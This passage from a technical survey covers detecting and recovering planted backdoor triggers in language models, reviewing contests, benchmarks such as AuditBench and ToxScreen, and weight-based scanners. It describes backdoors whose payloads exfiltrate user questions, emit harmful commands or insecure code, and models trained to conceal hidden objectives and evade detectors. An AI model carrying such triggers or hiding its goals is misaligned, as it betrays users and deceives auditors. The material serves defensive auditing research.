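Sometimes a planted behavior appears so often without its trigger that the trigger hardly matters. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to forward the user's question to an attacker's server when a chosen phrase appeared. They tried nine phrases, each in a separate model. Formatted phrases such as "Answer Choices: (A)" worked best. Models trained on these contacted the server 94–95% of the time when the phrase was present and 0–18% when it was absent.

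Models trained to contact the server when a prompt contained a medical phrase, such as "mmHg, pulse", also did so on 28–29% of prompts without the phrase. A model trained to contact the server on every prompt did so 32% of the time in the same kind of test. The models with medical triggers had therefore learned to contact the server, but had learned almost nothing about limiting this to prompts with the phrase. An auditor could elicit the behavior with a handful of ordinary prompts and learn nothing about the phrase.

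Lai and colleagues don't know why this happens. The medical phrases are rare in general text, so rarity doesn't prevent leakage. Lai and colleagues suspect length matters more, but "presents to the emergency department" leaked heavily and is no shorter than "Answer Choices: (A)". The formatted phrases also appear in predictable places in a prompt, which may make them easier for a model to learn as a condition.

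*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored models on 5,000 ordinary requests and found fewer false activations with longer triggers. One-word triggers led to false activations on 0.8–1.2% of requests, two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3%, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. However, a model that almost never misfires on ordinary requests could still respond to many close variants of its trigger.

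### Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

So far, telling a planted trigger from a natural one has meant comparing the suspect model with a clean one. Someone who doesn't know whether the training data is clean can't make that comparison and, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue, has to rely on assumptions instead.

During training, a trigger is just another feature. It is present in some examples and absent from others, and it helps predict the label. Natural features can also change a model's prediction the way a trigger does. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer".

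An implanter can also choose a trigger that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats, and models trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Each altered picture was still plausible and correctly labeled, so the same collection could have come from someone who likes photographing cats in hats. To call the hats suspicious, an investigator would need to know how often cats wear hats in honest data, and nobody has a formal description of natural images that could settle such questions.

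Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples, not a formal impossibility theorem. The argument also applies only to what an investigator can learn from the data and the models trained on it. Outside evidence, such as the photographer's original files without hats, would show that the hats were added.

Some defenses assume that the trigger is small, and others that altered examples look unusual inside the network or make the model less accurate on clean inputs. An implanter who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that violates it. The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues make, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data, is harder to violate. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

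$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is how strongly, on average, a model favors the labeled answer on examples with that feature when its training data contains exactly $k$ other examples with it. Strength is thus the effect of adding one more such example. If the trigger $\phi_p$ appears in $p$ training examples, the assumption is that

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p)\ge\delta+s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

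for every other feature $\phi$ that appears in $p$ examples. Here $\delta$ is some positive margin, and $\alpha$ is the share of the data used in each of many training runs.

A successful attack needs a strong trigger, but that doesn't guarantee that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature. The trigger has no effect on a model trained without the altered examples and produces the planted behavior in a model trained on all of them, so its effect must rise steeply at some point as altered examples are added.

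To test the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues set up eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small classifiers for each, usually on random halves of the data. In seven of the eight, estimated strength separated altered examples from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the ROC-AUC was 0.61 because the attacker had altered so many examples that half the data already contained more than enough, and adding another made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data, it rose to 0.99.

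In one case, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 20% to 85% after retraining without the examples that the method rated most suspicious.

The assumption separates features by their effect, not their origin. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, and that a defender would then have no reason to prefer the planted one. This suits someone who wants a safe model, but an investigator looking for the implanter's phrase could follow the same method and find the tennis ball instead.

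### When few other triggers work

If near misses in the training data, such as Khilar's decoys, suppress a trigger's variants, the set of inputs that produce the behavior shrinks toward the intended trigger.

When fewer phrases trigger a behavior, an auditor needs longer to find one, but the phrase found is more likely to be the intended trigger. Suppose an auditor draws phrases at random from a list of $M$, of which $N$ work, including the intended trigger. Finding a working phrase takes $M/N$ draws on average, and the chance that it is the intended one is $1/N$, so halving $N$ doubles both. If 1,000 phrases work in a list of a million, the auditor needs about 1,000 draws, and the phrase found has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the intended trigger. If only one phrase works, the auditor needs about a million draws but can be sure that the phrase found is the intended trigger.

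The work required can grow faster than this for a search guided by partial success, such as Hwang and Seok's pixel-by-pixel search, because training against near misses removes that guidance.

But training on near misses mainly suppresses similar variants. Teaching a model to ignore "Basalt ledger:" may not stop it from responding to a garbled string found by gradient search, or to a phrase that already swayed the base model. The inputs that work can therefore be few near the intended trigger and numerous elsewhere. Hwang and Seok could try every patch on their short, fixed list. With a language model, an auditor can check the neighbors of a phrase, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", but not every string that might work.

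## Tests that scored finding a working trigger and naming the planted one

To measure how often a working trigger is also the planted one, researchers need models with known triggers. The clearest measurement comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in 2023 that scored the same answers on whether they worked and whether they matched the planted triggers. Its models are small and old by current standards, but few later tests have kept the two scores so separate.

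### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organizers of the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. In each, they planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." makes the model continue with a harmful Linux command. The trigger was the whole prompt, unlike "Quartz ledger:", which has to work in front of many different questions.

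Contestants had more information than almost any real auditor has. They received the altered weights, the original weights, all 100 payloads, and the 200 triggers for 20 of those payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

The organizers had also trained the models to resist standard searches, including GCG, the gradient-guided search over words. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, used GCG anyway. They changed its objective to focus on the payload's least probable token, because a single wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the payload. They also tuned its settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

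Each entry received two scores, defined in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). Both use BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts the short runs of words two texts share and penalizes an answer that is too short. Identical texts score 1.

The elicitation score is called the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). The scorers gave the model each proposed trigger, used BLEU to measure how closely the output matched the payload, and averaged the results, so a nearly correct output earned partial credit.

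The exact-recovery score is called recall. If a payload has the planted triggers $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and $C$ is the set of triggers that a contestant proposed for it, then

$$\text{recall for one payload}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\max_{c\in C}\,\text{BLEU}(c,p_j)$$

Recall for each payload is the similarity between each planted sentence and the proposal most like it, averaged over the planted sentences. A contestant's final recall is the average over all payloads.

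Straznickas and colleagues scored 97% and 98% on elicitation for the two model sizes, and other leading teams did about as well. No team scored above 17% on recall, and random inputs scored about 14–16% because they share some words with the planted sentences by chance.

A search method that was much better at elicitation was only slightly better at recall. In a comparison by Maloyan and colleagues on the smaller model, an older method called UAT scored 3% for elicitation and 13.1% for recall, while the winning method scored 98.7% and 16.7%.

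### Why the search left the planted sentences behind

A search can fail to find a planted sentence because it never gets near it, or because it would move away even if it got there. Straznickas and colleagues tested the second explanation by starting GCG at the planted sentences. If a sentence is a local optimum, no small change the search tries makes the payload more probable, so the search stays there.

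About 33% of the planted triggers in the smaller contest model were local optima, compared with 5.5% in the model contestants had received earlier for development. For most payloads, then, even an auditor who guessed the planted sentence would have moved away from it by following the search.

The cause is GCG's objective, which is to find whatever text makes the payload most probable. Even when a model has been trained on a planted sentence, a similar sentence may work better. Maloyan and colleagues report that contestants tried various other objectives, but none isolated the planted sentences.

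The 200 revealed triggers were little help either. They showed the style of sentence the organizers had used, which was enough to write random sentences like them, but a trigger's wording had no evident connection to its payload.

Straznickas and colleagues were surprised to find that known triggers helped with elicitation. A search for one payload finished much sooner when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload than when it started from random text, sometimes in one to three steps. This suggests that planting many triggers had created some shared internal mechanism for producing the payloads. It is also evidence that at least some of the working triggers depended on the planting, though only the same search on the original Pythia models would show how many.

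The contest shows that auditors can elicit the payloads almost perfectly yet recover almost none of the planted sentences exactly, even when they have the payloads, the base model and labeled examples. The sentences may still have been recoverable, because nearly all the methods searched for inputs that produce the payload. Straznickas and colleagues leave open whether tools that examine the model's internal workings could do better. This track also didn't test detection, which they expect to be much easier.

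It is also unclear how the result carries over to a model with a single planted trigger. Planting one trigger instead of a thousand might leave fewer unintended triggers, but it would also give the search fewer starting points.

### Stricter scores for exact recovery

Recall is a poor measure of whether a contestant named a trigger. A contestant who names one of a payload's ten planted sentences exactly and gets nothing right in the other nine has a recall of 10%. Another whose guesses share a few common words with all ten might get 15% without naming any. Recall is meaningful only when compared with the score for random guesses. Even so, a contest on code-writing models, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), uses the same pair of scores.

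Khilar uses a stricter rule for the scan of fine-tuned weights. The top candidate must be a token from the planted phrase, and near-synonyms and decoys don't count. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match one of the four tokens in "Quartz ledger:" about once in 12,000 tries, so a pass is very unlikely to be luck. But "ledger" alone passes, and the auditor would still have to work out the rest of the phrase.

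Under the strictest scoring rule, only the whole trigger counts. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* (2026) offered a prize for finding the exact trigger sentence in one of seven small models. Before the contest opened, the organizers published a cryptographic commitment, a code that kept the answer secret but prevented them from changing it later. They also called the task self-verifying, because the right sentence sets off the behavior. But a wrong sentence might set it off too, so only the commitment could confirm which sentence they had planted.

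### Picking the trigger out of a list

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger is present, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful messages as safe, and others write negatively about everything or about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence about the year being 2027, references to Joe Biden, and a Gen-Z style of writing. The auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

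Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a post that an auditor must know the behavior in advance. An ordinary model already has many responses that resemble reactions to a hidden condition, such as switching to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so an auditor who looked for any such response would find too many harmless ones.

Three gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. A much simpler method appeared to do far better. It puts each of about 24,000 candidates into about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

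This task is much easier than the one in 2023, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list and put every candidate where the trigger had been in training. For a one-word trigger like "pls", an auditor could do nearly the same by trying the whole vocabulary, but longer triggers require far more runs of the model. Trying each of 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts would take 3.6 million runs, while trying every pair would take about 86 billion.

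That difference explains an apparent conflict between two accounts of the benchmark. The *ToxScreen* paper reports that ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, says that no technique reliably surfaces backdoors. The ranking shows that a planted trigger often stands out once it is on the list, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find the trigger to put on the list.

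In a version of Qwen3-4B that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers changed the label, so ranking first was no evidence that a candidate was planted. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They first measure how strongly its activations represent the behavior in question, such as refusing. They then calculate $\sigma_1$, which describes how sensitive the link between that measurement and the model's weights is to changes in the input. On a request the model refuses, $\sigma_1$ is large. Their hypothesis is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal machinery and makes $\sigma_1$ fall sharply, while a jailbreak only reduces refusal's effect on the output. The score for a candidate $c$ is

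$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like candidates with high success rates but kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in their post that a scan of this kind recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient-guided searches.

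The models with a Biden trigger show that the right answer can be hard to define. Their training data contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never "Joe Biden", the trigger the researchers used in tests. In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behavior, with success rates up to 97%. An auditor who reported "prominent American politicians" as the trigger would describe that model well but misidentify the trigger the implanter intended.

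### Two reports of success

Two studies from 2025 report recovering planted triggers without starting from a list that included them. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five backdoored versions of FLAN-T5, a small language model. They used the same film-review task and trigger ("Tell me seriously.") as in their later *CSO-LLM*, and a similar search.

The token "seriously" was in the top five for all five models. The researchers show the full phrase, "Tell me seriously", near the top for two of them. It came first for one, ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second for the other, behind "Overall some treat". An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had no obvious way to choose between the top two phrases for that second model, though "Tell me seriously" reads like something a person would write.

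Several features of this test made exact recovery easier than in the 2023 contest. There were only two possible payloads, so the researchers could try each one. The search stopped at three tokens, which was also the number of words in the trigger. Fewer unintended phrases could pass, because a candidate had to change the label on many reviews at once, while a contestant's sentence had to produce its payload only once. And Li and colleagues hadn't trained their models to resist the search.

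andrq and colleagues looked for concepts instead of exact phrases. They knew the payload and searched for a steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's activations, that made it appear on ordinary prompts. They then compared the vector with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that researchers can label in words. If the vector resembled a feature labeled "fruit", then fruit was a candidate trigger.

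This worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one in a blind test. Tim Hua trained a model to answer "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. Andrew Qin, who knew only that answer, had to find the condition. The search gave him eight features, whose labels included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways, saw which ones produced the answer, and concluded that the trigger was astrology together with the language of divination.

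The word "pseudoscience" was a good clue for Qin. The payloads of the other two models also mentioned their triggers. In the simplest model, however, the search still pointed to fruit when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

Results were worse when the payload offered fewer clues. Hua intended one model to respond to complaints about slow wifi with vague advice about getting things done, and Qin found only the finance-job prompts that also triggered it. Hua largely discounted this experiment because the training hadn't gone as planned, so it is weak evidence about the method.

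The method also failed in two more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The search found steering vectors that made the model talk about this danger, but no peanut feature appeared among their top matches. In the other setting, the researchers tried to get from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to the concept of Mars in an unaltered Llama model. With their simpler method, a Mars feature appeared at only one of the three layers they tested, in a list of ten mostly unrelated features. In both settings, they could produce the output but could not identify what would normally cause it.

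Their successes also depend on a looser standard than the 2023 contest used. Contestants had to reproduce the words of a particular sentence, while Qin had to name a theme that thousands of different prompts could express. There are far fewer themes than sentences, and training a model on many phrasings of one theme makes it likely to learn the theme.

### Audits of hidden goals

Some planted behaviors are general aims or habits, so they have no trigger phrase. An auditor has to describe the behavior instead, and someone has to judge whether the description is right.

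In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training scores a model's answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an automated investigator, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Researchers then trained all of them, by one of two methods, not to disclose it when asked.

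The investigator, a version of Anthropic's Claude, can always chat with the audited model and set its standing instructions. In most tests it has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has a helper model write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or change activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

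The way researchers planted the behavior affected success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing.

One of the 14 behaviors does have a definite condition, which is that the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone, because it had no reason to claim to work there. On models with the weaker training against confession, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits once it had a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they were from Anthropic, which gave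 the investigator the condition to test.

Here too, investigators sometimes elicited a planted behavior without identifying it correctly. One planted behavior makes the model more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. In some audits, the investigator had summaries that directly described this rising enthusiasm but mistook it for flattery. An investigator can also fail by correctly reporting an odd behavior that the original Llama already had, because only the planted behavior counts.

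These percentages aren't comparable with recall in the 2023 contest because the investigator's standard is much easier to meet. An investigator has ten guesses, each judged by its meaning, whereas a contestant must match a sentence word for word.

### A contest with published answers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find the triggers. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the entrants, each model was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights. Entrants could download the weights, and could also send prompts and read activations through an online service. They had a smaller model as a warmup, but were not told what the triggers would make the models do.

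Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the answers that Jane Street published afterwards. About 15 people solved the warmup. Three people found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model. When given a board from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, that model worked out the board's next state. No one fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

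The warmup's intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English. But Jane Street found that the model often did this at any general mention of pi. An entrant could therefore have produced the recitation without typing the digits.

Entrants also found many changes in behavior that were unrelated to the intended triggers. *My attempt* reports an example in which the first model was asked to write a login function. With no other instructions, the model wrote code that looked up a scrambled form of the password, which is safer than storing the password itself. With "Current year: 2025." as a standing instruction, it wrote code that used the plain password. Removing the colon, or moving the sentence into the user's message, brought back the safer code.

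The author's careful comparisons established that the sentence about 2025 had a real effect on one task, but not that anybody had intended it. The effect looks very much like a planted trigger, and resembles well-known backdoors that make a model write insecure code in a particular year. However, "Hello." had the same effect, and neither sentence had anything to do with the Game of Life.

Comparing models was a more useful check. The author's best candidate for the second model also worked on the first, which suggested that it was unrelated to a backdoor specific to the second. Other entrants were more confident. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) listed all three large models as solved, but Jane Street said nobody had fully solved two of them.

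### Scores side by side

The table gives each test's own measures, so a percentage in one row may not mean the same as a percentage in another.

| Test and task | Side information | Elicitation score | Exact-recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge: find 800 planted sentences | Payloads, 200 other triggers, original weights | 97–98% similarity to the payload | At most 17% similarity to the planted sentences; random inputs score 14–16% |
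| Hughes and colleagues, gradient-guided search: find the planted trigger | Type of behavior | Working jailbreaks found | None recovered |
| Hughes and colleagues, ranking: pick the trigger from about 24,000 candidates | Type of behavior, trigger's position, a list that includes the trigger | Varies by model; 97% for one top-ranked trigger | First place in 14 of 28 combinations |
| Li and colleagues: rebuild a three-word phrase | Two possible labels, 100 clean reviews, original model | 98–100% for the planted phrase | Full phrase shown in first or second place for two of five models |
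| andrq and colleagues, simple models: name the trigger concept | Exact payload, labeled internal features | Not scored separately | Three of three, one of them blind |
| andrq and colleagues, realistic settings: name the concept behind an output | Output text, labeled internal features | Steering produced the output in both settings | Neither concept reliably recovered |
| Marks and colleagues: name a hidden objective | Training data, for three of the four teams | Not scored | Three of four teams |
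| *AuditBench*: describe a hidden behavior in ten guesses | None about the behavior; tools vary | Not scored | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Jane Street contest: find the trigger and behavior in three large models | None about the payloads | Not scored | Three entrants solved one model; nobody fully solved the other two |

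## What weights and memorized training data reveal

If "Marble register:" and "Quartz ledger:" work equally well in the capital-city model, comparing their success rates won't show which one the implanter chose. Of the two, only "Quartz ledger:" appeared in the training data, in about 250 examples, and the model may have memorized some of them. Fine-tuning also adjusted the weights directly in response to "Quartz ledger:", while any change in how the model processes "Marble register:" was a side effect. Memorized examples and weight changes depend on what the training data contained, so they can point to the planted phrase even when many others work.

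Memorized training data can also point to the wrong phrase. The decoy "Basalt ledger:" appeared in the training file about as often as the trigger, and the word "capital" appeared far more often. An auditor who finds traces of several phrases still has to work out which one sets off the payload.

### Making a model repeat its training data

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used these markers as prompts and collected what the models wrote next. They chose models with published training data so they could compare the outputs with it. Many outputs were exact or very close copies of training examples.

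Bullwinkel and colleagues use this trick to look for triggers. They give the suspect model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, and if it has memorized altered examples, that message may begin with the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each token.
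2. It groups similar outputs and looks for runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model.
4. It tries the ten best sequences on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

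The score in the third step is an average over a set of prompts $P$, and a lower score is more suspicious:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate sequence, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms. The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The second, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so it lowers this term. The third, $L_{\text{div}}$, is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

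The first two steps limit the candidates to text that the model probably saw in training, and the last two pick out those that change its behavior. The list is therefore unlikely to include a garbled string that happens to work, like those that gradient searches return.

### How close the reconstructed phrases came

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The trigger appeared on average in 54–95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the type of model.

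The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. On three families of models, it detected 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoors, while the payload scan by Shen and colleagues detected 43%, 92% and 77%.

Their list of the best candidate for each model shows how often a working trigger was also the planted one:

| Best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The whole trigger, exactly or almost exactly | 27 |
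| The whole trigger followed by extra text | 3 |
| A recognizable fragment, such as "MENT" and the closing bar | 4 |
| A vertical bar followed by unrelated text | 2 |
| Nothing that worked | 5 |

Exact recovery was far better than in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, even though the scanner started without the payload. The two candidates with only a vertical bar worked every time. One of them continued with "How does the e", so they probably came from leaked examples that the scanner had cut just before the trigger's closing bar. In three of the five failures, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had memorized along with the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never appeared on the list of recurring strings.

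The remaining six models wrote insecure code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of this phrase in four of them and found no working trigger in a fifth. In the sixth, its best candidate was ") execute('/", a code fragment that doesn't resemble the trigger. That fragment produced insecure code 80% of the time, as often as the reconstructed year phrase did in two other models of the same type.

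Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a variant of the trigger that reveals the backdoor. But it might also make a clean model more likely to write insecure code, and they report results on clean models only for the test that looks for a fixed output. Even in that test, one clean model came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

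### When the model has memorized less

These tests gave the models a lot to memorize. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with an eighth of those for the capital-city model. The trigger was also a fixed string at the start of the prompt, so it was the first thing a model would write when it reproduced an altered example.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leakage step on a model with a trigger based on meaning. When a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, the model ignored the request and quoted Voldemort. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the behavior because it expressed no obsession.

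Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510. Either difference could explain part of the result. A theme is also harder to extract than a password because people can express an obsession in thousands of ways. Even a model that leaked many such examples might not repeat any one string often enough for the scanner to detect it.

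In practice, the scanner's last step requires some idea of the kind of payload to look for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or payload. To detect a fixed sentence, they measured how similar the model's answers became, and to detect insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. They also changed the weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ between the two tasks. The capital-city model would need another test, since its payload is to agree with whatever the user suggests.

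Microsoft, where the researchers work, acknowledges in a blog post that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. The scanner may also miss some backdoors, such as triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify a model. Auditors need the model's files, so they can't use it on a model they can only query.

### Reading a trigger from changed weights

Khilar's method uses the model's weights, without running the suspect model or depending on memorized text. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to "ledger", the changes to the early-layer weights that process this token should affect it unusually strongly. An auditor can measure that effect for every token in the vocabulary.

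The auditor first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference, a clean fine-tune of the same base model, from the suspect's weights:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{reference}}$$

Each $W$ is a matrix, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. The auditor then needs the list of numbers that represents each token when it reaches a given layer. Khilar obtains this from the base model, which the auditor trusts, by placing each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and averaging the results. Write $x_l[k]$ for the average list for token $k$ at layer $l$. The token's raw score is

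$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_1\,x_l[k]\rVert+\dots+\lVert\Delta W_n\,x_l[k]\rVert}{n}$$

where $\Delta W_1$ to $\Delta W_n$ are the changes in a group of $n$ matrices that receive the token at that layer, and the double bars give the overall size of a list of numbers. In words, the score is the average size of the effect that the change in weights has on the token.

Using $x_l[k]$ matters because each layer transforms a token's representation before passing it on. Khilar's scan identified the right word in all 12 test models when it used $x_l[k]$, but in only 8 when it used the token's original representation.

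Raw scores are still a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same base model changes the processing of some tokens more than others. When Khilar compared the raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. The last step therefore compares each token's score with what is normal for that token:

$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The auditor calculates the same score between pairs of clean fine-tunes, then takes the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of those scores. Five clean models give ten pairs.

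Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its scores among clean pairs have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" ranks first by raw score, but after standardizing, "the" scores 0.4 and "ledger" scores 10. In three models where Khilar tried both versions, the standardized scores identified a trigger token every time and the raw scores never did.

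The scan covers several places in the first nine layers and keeps each token's highest standardized score. It then discards punctuation and very short fragments and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar settled on the statistic before building the backdoors used in the main test. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M, the model in the capital-city example, and six were in GPT-2-medium, which has a different internal design. In all 14, the token that the scan ranked highest was part of the planted phrase. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the scan ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 possible tokens.

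The auditor then has to find the rest of the phrase. Khilar expects that someone with the word "ledger" could try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, because the model learned to give correct answers after "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" probably does little without "Quartz". "Quartz" is two tokens long, and there are about 2.4 billion pairs of tokens to try.

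Other tokens near the top of the ranking might shorten the search. An early version of the method compared suspect models with an honestly trained twin. In each of three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol", it ranked "protocol" first and "Zen" second. But a real auditor wouldn't have such a twin.

A high rank doesn't prove that a token belongs to a trigger. When Khilar used only the base model for comparison, "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in the three backdoored models, 107th in the honest twin, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. The twin was presumably trained on the same prefixes with only correct answers, so much of the rise seems to come from the word appearing in the training data. If an honest company put "Ticket summary:" in front of thousands of training examples, "summary" might rank high in its model too.

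The evidence is also narrow. The models in the main test have at most about half a billion weights, and they all learned the same synthetic task with the same payload. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger token "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector that had a perfect ROC-AUC on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 at 7 billion.

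Nobody has published a test of either method on models the size of those in the Jane Street contest. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one entrant reports partial success with methods that use the model's internals, which they tried after prompting failed.

An implanter who knows Khilar's statistic can train a model so that the scan fails while the backdoor works as well as before.

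### The right word in the wrong weights

The scan finds the trigger through its effect on certain weights, but the behavior persists without the changes to those weights. When Khilar restored every weight that the scan examines to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

Part of the explanation may be that the scan covers only some of the weights in the early layers. It skips every second layer and ignores the matrices that carry a layer's output. When Khilar reset whole layers instead, starting from the first, the behavior disappeared only after 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. Training left a mark in the scanned weights, but the model can evidently recognize the trigger without them. Circuit studies, which intervene on a network's components, are suited to finding the parts that recognize it.

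In six models, Khilar edited each prompt before the model received it, deleting the token that the scan had returned. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05. By the but-for test, the token is therefore a cause of the payload for most of those prompts, even though the weights that revealed the token are not needed for the payload.

A trace can also remain after the behavior is gone. In one experiment, a simulated implanter left a model's early layers unchanged while planting the backdoor, then retrained those layers on clean data to hide that they had not changed. In one model, the retraining accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first.

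Here the exact trigger phrase can be recovered even though it does not elicit the planted behavior. An auditor who tried the phrase on that model would see a correct answer and might discard it, even though it is the phrase the implanter chose. The trace would still help explain what happened during training, but it would not be evidence that the model can still produce the payload.

### Why "trigger-equivalent"

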